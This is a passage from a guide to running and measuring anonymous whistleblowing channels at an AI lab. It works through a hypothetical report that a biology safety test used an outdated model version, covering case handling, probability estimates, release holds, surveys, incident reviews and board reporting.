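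The engineer also needs standing permission to read the logs, because asking the testing team for them would reveal that someone had made a report. Checking the last ten releases at the same time would help hide the report and show whether the lab often tests the wrong version.

The case officer should use the mailbox only to ask for information that isn't in the records, such as "Which of the biology tests do you mean?" or "Are you worried that someone could identify you?" Terracol advises assessing the risk to the reporter when the report arrives and throughout the case. The engineer shouldn't wait for the replies, which may never come.

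The head of biology testing deserves a hearing too. Terracol's guide calls for presuming people innocent and letting them respond, without telling them anything that could reveal the reporter. The engineer could ask, "The log shows the version of March 2. Is there a later run?" Because the question is based on the log, the engineer need not mention a report. The head of testing may also have a good answer, such as a second test whose results the team stored elsewhere.

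### How much one report should count

The case officer has to decide how seriously to take a one-sentence anonymous report before the engineer has checked anything. A missing name is a poor guide to credibility, although internal auditors tend to find anonymous allegations less credible than named ones. It is better to ask how much more likely such a report is if the problem is real than if it isn't.

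Suppose 10% of the lab's releases have a serious mismatch between the tested version and the released one, and that someone reports a mismatch 30% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. Out of 1,000 releases, 100 would have a mismatch, and 30 of those would lead to a report. The other 900 would lead to 90 mistaken reports. Only 30 of the 120 reports would be correct, so a report raises the probability of a mismatch from 10% to 25%.

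The same calculation is shorter in odds, which start at 1 to 9 that there is a problem. A report is three times as likely when the problem is real, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If a second person noticed the mismatch independently and also reports it, the odds triple again to 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the same person wrote both reports, the second adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 25%.

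The case officer usually can't tell whether two anonymous reports came from one person or from two independent people. If both seem equally likely after the officer has read the messages, the probability is halfway between 25% and 50%, or 37.5%. Two colleagues who heard the same rumor are not independent, so their reports should count for little more than one.

*Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025) advises counting repeated reports by one person about the same problem as a single report. A lab can apply that rule to anonymous reports only if reporters say they have reported the problem before or reuse their case number. The case officer can ask about earlier reports in the mailbox, and an honest yes prevents double counting while revealing very little about the reporter. A new fact that the engineer can check, such as the date of the test, is more useful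 than a second person's agreement.

A lab should take little reassurance from silence. With the same figures, 880 of the 1,000 releases would produce no report, and 70 of those would still have the problem. Hearing nothing therefore lowers the probability of a problem only from 10% to 8%.

No frontier lab has published real values for these percentages. A lab could start estimating its own by checking the versions of randomly chosen releases and recording how often reports turn out to be right. For the biology report, the estimate matters only for the few hours before the engineer compares the hashes. It matters for longer when no record can settle the question, as with the colleague's worry that even ten days of testing would be too short.

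### When the release should wait

ISO includes "preliminary measures" in triage, the first sorting of reports by likelihood and severity. For an AI lab, the most important of these measures is a short hold on the release.

Suppose a one-day delay costs the lab $2 million and there is a 25% chance of a problem. The delay is worthwhile if checking would prevent more than $8 million of expected harm when the problem is real, since a quarter of $8 million is $2 million. Nobody can estimate the harm from a badly tested model precisely, but if the correct test would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm, and the lab should wait.

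Most claims about versions wouldn't require a hold, because the engineer could check them on Tuesday morning. For the rest, the lab could adopt a rule that Thursday's release doesn't go ahead unless someone on the case has confirmed by noon on Wednesday that the versions match. Someone outside the release team should be able to order this 48-hour hold without giving a reason. Engineers could continue any work that the lab could later undo. A lab that publishes a model's weights has more reason to wait than one that keeps the model on its own servers, because it can't take the weights back.

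Holding a release can reveal that someone made a report, unless the lab compares versions before every release and delays for that check are normal. The routine check might also make the report unnecessary.

In this case the engineer finds on Tuesday that the team tested a version three weeks older than the one awaiting release. The lab had since trained the model further on scientific papers, and the outside specialist thinks this could have improved its knowledge of biology. The lab postpones the release by six days and repeats the test.

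### What the author hears

If a report concerns a release on Thursday, its author should get an answer on Monday night from a person who has read it, with a date for the next message. Terracol's guide recommends first feedback within three months and further feedback at least every three months. That schedule may suit a fraud investigation, but it is too slow for this release. It is also less frequent than the monthly updates that California requires for covered employees.

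Terracol's advice on what to tell the reporter is more useful. The organization should say which allegations it investigated, what it concluded about each, what it will correct, and any important limits on the investigation. It should treat its findings as provisional until the reporter has had a chance to comment. On Tuesday afternoon the case officer could write: "You were right. The test used a version from three weeks ago. We will repeat it on the current version before release. We don't yet know whether anyone was aware of the mistake."

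Showing the author the provisional findings is a useful technical check as well as a courtesy. The author may know that the team ran the test with a safeguard off and plans to repeat it with the safeguard on. If the engineer had found matching versions, the case officer should tell the author which records showed this, because the author might know they are wrong.

A lab also needs better categories for closing a case than "substantiated" and "unsubstantiated". Nowers and Terracol separate cases where an investigation found no wrongdoing from cases where it lacked evidence. They also separately count cases that led the organization to correct a weakness in its policies or controls, whether or not anyone had done wrong. For safety concerns, the case officer could record whether the facts were right, whether they mattered, and what the lab changed. A researcher who is wrong about the version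 still helps if the report reveals that the logs don't record hashes.

If the on-call staff ignore a report, nobody else may find out. Terracol recommends treating not following up as a failure to perform one's duties, with disciplinary consequences. Larger organizations should also have a separate place to complain about ignored reports, and the mailbox company could offer a button that sends an unanswered report to a director.

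### Eight reports among 3,000 people

Suppose the lab's channel receives eight safety reports in a year. That looks like a lot compared with company hotlines, since at NAVEX's rates a company of the lab's size would receive fewer than one product safety report a year.

The lab can compare the number of reports with the results of a staff survey. Suppose an outside body surveys the lab's staff, and the answers imply that 270 people had a serious safety concern during the year. Only eight reports came through the channel, or about one for every 34 people with a concern. The other 262 didn't necessarily stay silent. Many may have told a manager, and several may have had the same concern.

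The survey therefore has to ask people whom they told about their concerns. The table compares two hypothetical labs with the same number of reports and the same number of people with concerns. In this example, each report came from a different person who had told nobody else.

| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Told a manager, the safety team or someone else who could act | 182 | 32 |
| Used only the anonymous channel | 8 | 8 |
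| Told nobody who could act | 80 | 230 |
| Total with a serious concern | 270 | 270 |
| Share who stayed silent | 30% | 85% |

Most people at the first lab speak openly, and the channel adds a little to that. At the second lab, most concerns stay hidden because people are afraid or think speaking up is futile, and the channel hardly helps. The clearest measure of the channel itself is the share of people unwilling to speak openly who used it, which was 9% at the first lab (eight of 88) and 3% at the second (eight of 238). Neither figure is good, but the second lab has a much more urgent problem.

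ISO 37002 contains a similar warning that the number of reports is "not always a true reflection of the level of wrongdoing occurring", as quoted by Speeki, a company that sells assessments against the standard. Speeki also writes that an absence of reports "is evidence of the absence of trust". That goes too far, and Speeki later accepts in the same paper that low numbers may reflect a well-governed organization. Nowers and Terracol are more cautious and treat few reports as a possible sign that staff don't know about the system.

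### Looking back at incidents

Survey results depend on what people are willing to admit. A lab can get separate evidence by reviewing problems it has found. For each one, someone outside the team involved asks whether anyone knew about or suspected it earlier and, if so, whom they told.

Suppose the lab found 40 incidents in a year through tests, automated monitoring, customers, outside researchers and employees' reports. The look-back might give these results.

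| What had happened earlier | Incidents | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed | 14 | Better tests and monitoring |
| Someone knew but told nobody who could act | 14 | A safer or better-known way to report |
| Someone told a person who could act, but the problem continued | 9 | Better handling of reports |
| Someone told a person who could act, and the lab fixed it before it did harm | 3 | Nothing: the system worked |

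Someone knew about the problem earlier in 26 of the 40 cases. In 12 of those, the concern reached a person who could act, so 46% of the known problems surfaced. The lab dealt with only three of the 12 in time. A new hotline could have helped directly with at most the 14 cases in the second row. If the board saw only the eight hotline reports, it might spend money on posters promoting the hotline while managers ignored warnings they had already received.

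A case at the auditing firm EY would fit the third row. In 2016, according to PRI, an employee reported possible fraud at the payments company Wirecard. EY mishandled the investigation, and Wirecard collapsed four years later.

Published guidance on reporting systems contains little about such look-backs. Nowers and Terracol come closest, listing "missed whistleblowing cases" among the risks a board should hear about. The US Justice Department expects companies to analyze the root causes of misconduct, and its 2026 enforcement policy kept that expectation, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. But a root-cause analysis may identify only the technical failure unless someone also asks who knew about the problem.

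The results depend on what the lab counts as an incident. The lab should include near misses, which are problems that employees reported and colleagues fixed before any harm. Without them, the last row will be almost empty and the system will look worse than it is. The lab can't include problems that nobody has found, so the 46% estimate covers only discovered problems.

After an incident, some people will sincerely believe they had suspected the problem all along, and others will hide that they knew, so dated messages are better evidence than recollections. The lab should promise not to punish anyone for admitting that they knew and stayed silent, and should let people answer through the outside mailbox. The reviewers should match incidents with anonymous reports by subject and never ask who wrote them.

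### Testing the channel

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is a set of questions that prosecutors use to judge a company's efforts to prevent misconduct. Prosecutors should ask whether employees know about the company's hotline and feel comfortable using it, whether the company measures how quickly it responds, whether it looks for patterns across reports, and whether it tests the hotline, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish".

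An AI lab's auditor could do this by submitting an invented report without warning the staff on call. The biology report would make a good test. The auditor would record how long a person took to answer, whether anyone on the conflict list opened the file, and whether the engineer compared hashes or trusted the labels. One director should know about the test in advance and be ready to stop it before the lab delays a real release.

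A few successful tests are weak evidence that the channel works, because even if half of all reports got lost, four tests would all succeed one time in 16. Test reports also don't show whether frightened employees would use the channel, so they don't replace the survey.

A lab can check the design of its reporting system before anyone uses it. Terracol's self-assessment tool, which is in line with ISO 37002, has 130 questions in eight areas and is meant to find anything that could undermine such a system. But staff may not trust even a well-designed system, so good answers to all 130 questions would not show that concerns reach anyone.

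Response times from real reports are easy to collect but can be misleading. If the lab answers seven of its eight reports within an hour and the eighth after 30 days, the median is at most an hour and the average is just under four days, and neither shows that someone waited a month. With so few reports, the board can look at each response time separately. It should ignore automatic acknowledgements and check whether the first real answer came before the decision that the report was about.

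### What happened to the reporters

A year after each report, the lab should check whether the reporter has suffered for it. Speeki's list of measures based on ISO 37002 covers reporters' later employment, including whether they left and why. If reporters gave their names, the lab can check their performance ratings and promotions, as it would for open dissenters.

A lab can't track what happens to an anonymous reporter, but it can track what happens to the reporter's whole team. Suppose 30 people work on biology testing and related projects, and about three normally leave each year. If nine leave in the year after the report, a director should find out why. They may have left for an unrelated reason, such as a competitor's recruiting drive. Tracking the whole team also covers anyone a manager wrongly suspected, and it avoids creating a list of people who may have written the report, which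 would be dangerous if it leaked.

The case officer can also use the mailbox to ask whether anything has happened to the reporter since that they connect with their report. Nowers and Terracol recommend asking people who complained of retaliation about their experience, first when the case closes and again after six months or a year. A lab could ask every reporter, though those who have left the company may never see the question.

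Nowers and Terracol also recommend recording how anyone learned an anonymous reporter's identity: whether the reporter chose to reveal it, a case handler disclosed it, or someone worked it out from the circumstances. Even one disclosure by a handler matters more than a good average on any other measure.

### Figures for the board and the public

Publishing results helps counter the belief that reporting changes nothing, as Terracol argues in *Organisations that hear their people, earn their trust* (2025). For small numbers, however, Nowers and Terracol suggest ranges such as "1–3", with exact figures only above three or five. A range doesn't hide the number if readers can work it out by subtraction. If a lab says it received eight reports, six of them about testing, readers can tell that two were about something else, even if the lab lists those as "1–3".

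The table lists what the invented lab's board (excluding any director implicated in a case) should see and what the lab could publish once a year.

| Figure | For the board | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| People with a serious concern who told nobody able to act | 80 of 270, with the survey's response rate | 30%, with the response rate |
| Incidents that someone knew about earlier | 26 of 40, with whom they told and what followed | 26 of 40, without describing any incident |
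| Safety reports through the channel | 8, with the outcome of each | 8, with no breakdown by team or subject |
| Time to a first answer from a person | Each time, and whether it came before the decision at issue | Share answered within one working day |
| Releases delayed or tests repeated because of a report | Each case | A range, such as "1–3" |
| Test reports | Number sent, and every failure | Number sent and number handled correctly |
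| Reporters' careers a year later | Comparison with similar colleagues, and any identity revealed | Results combined over several years |
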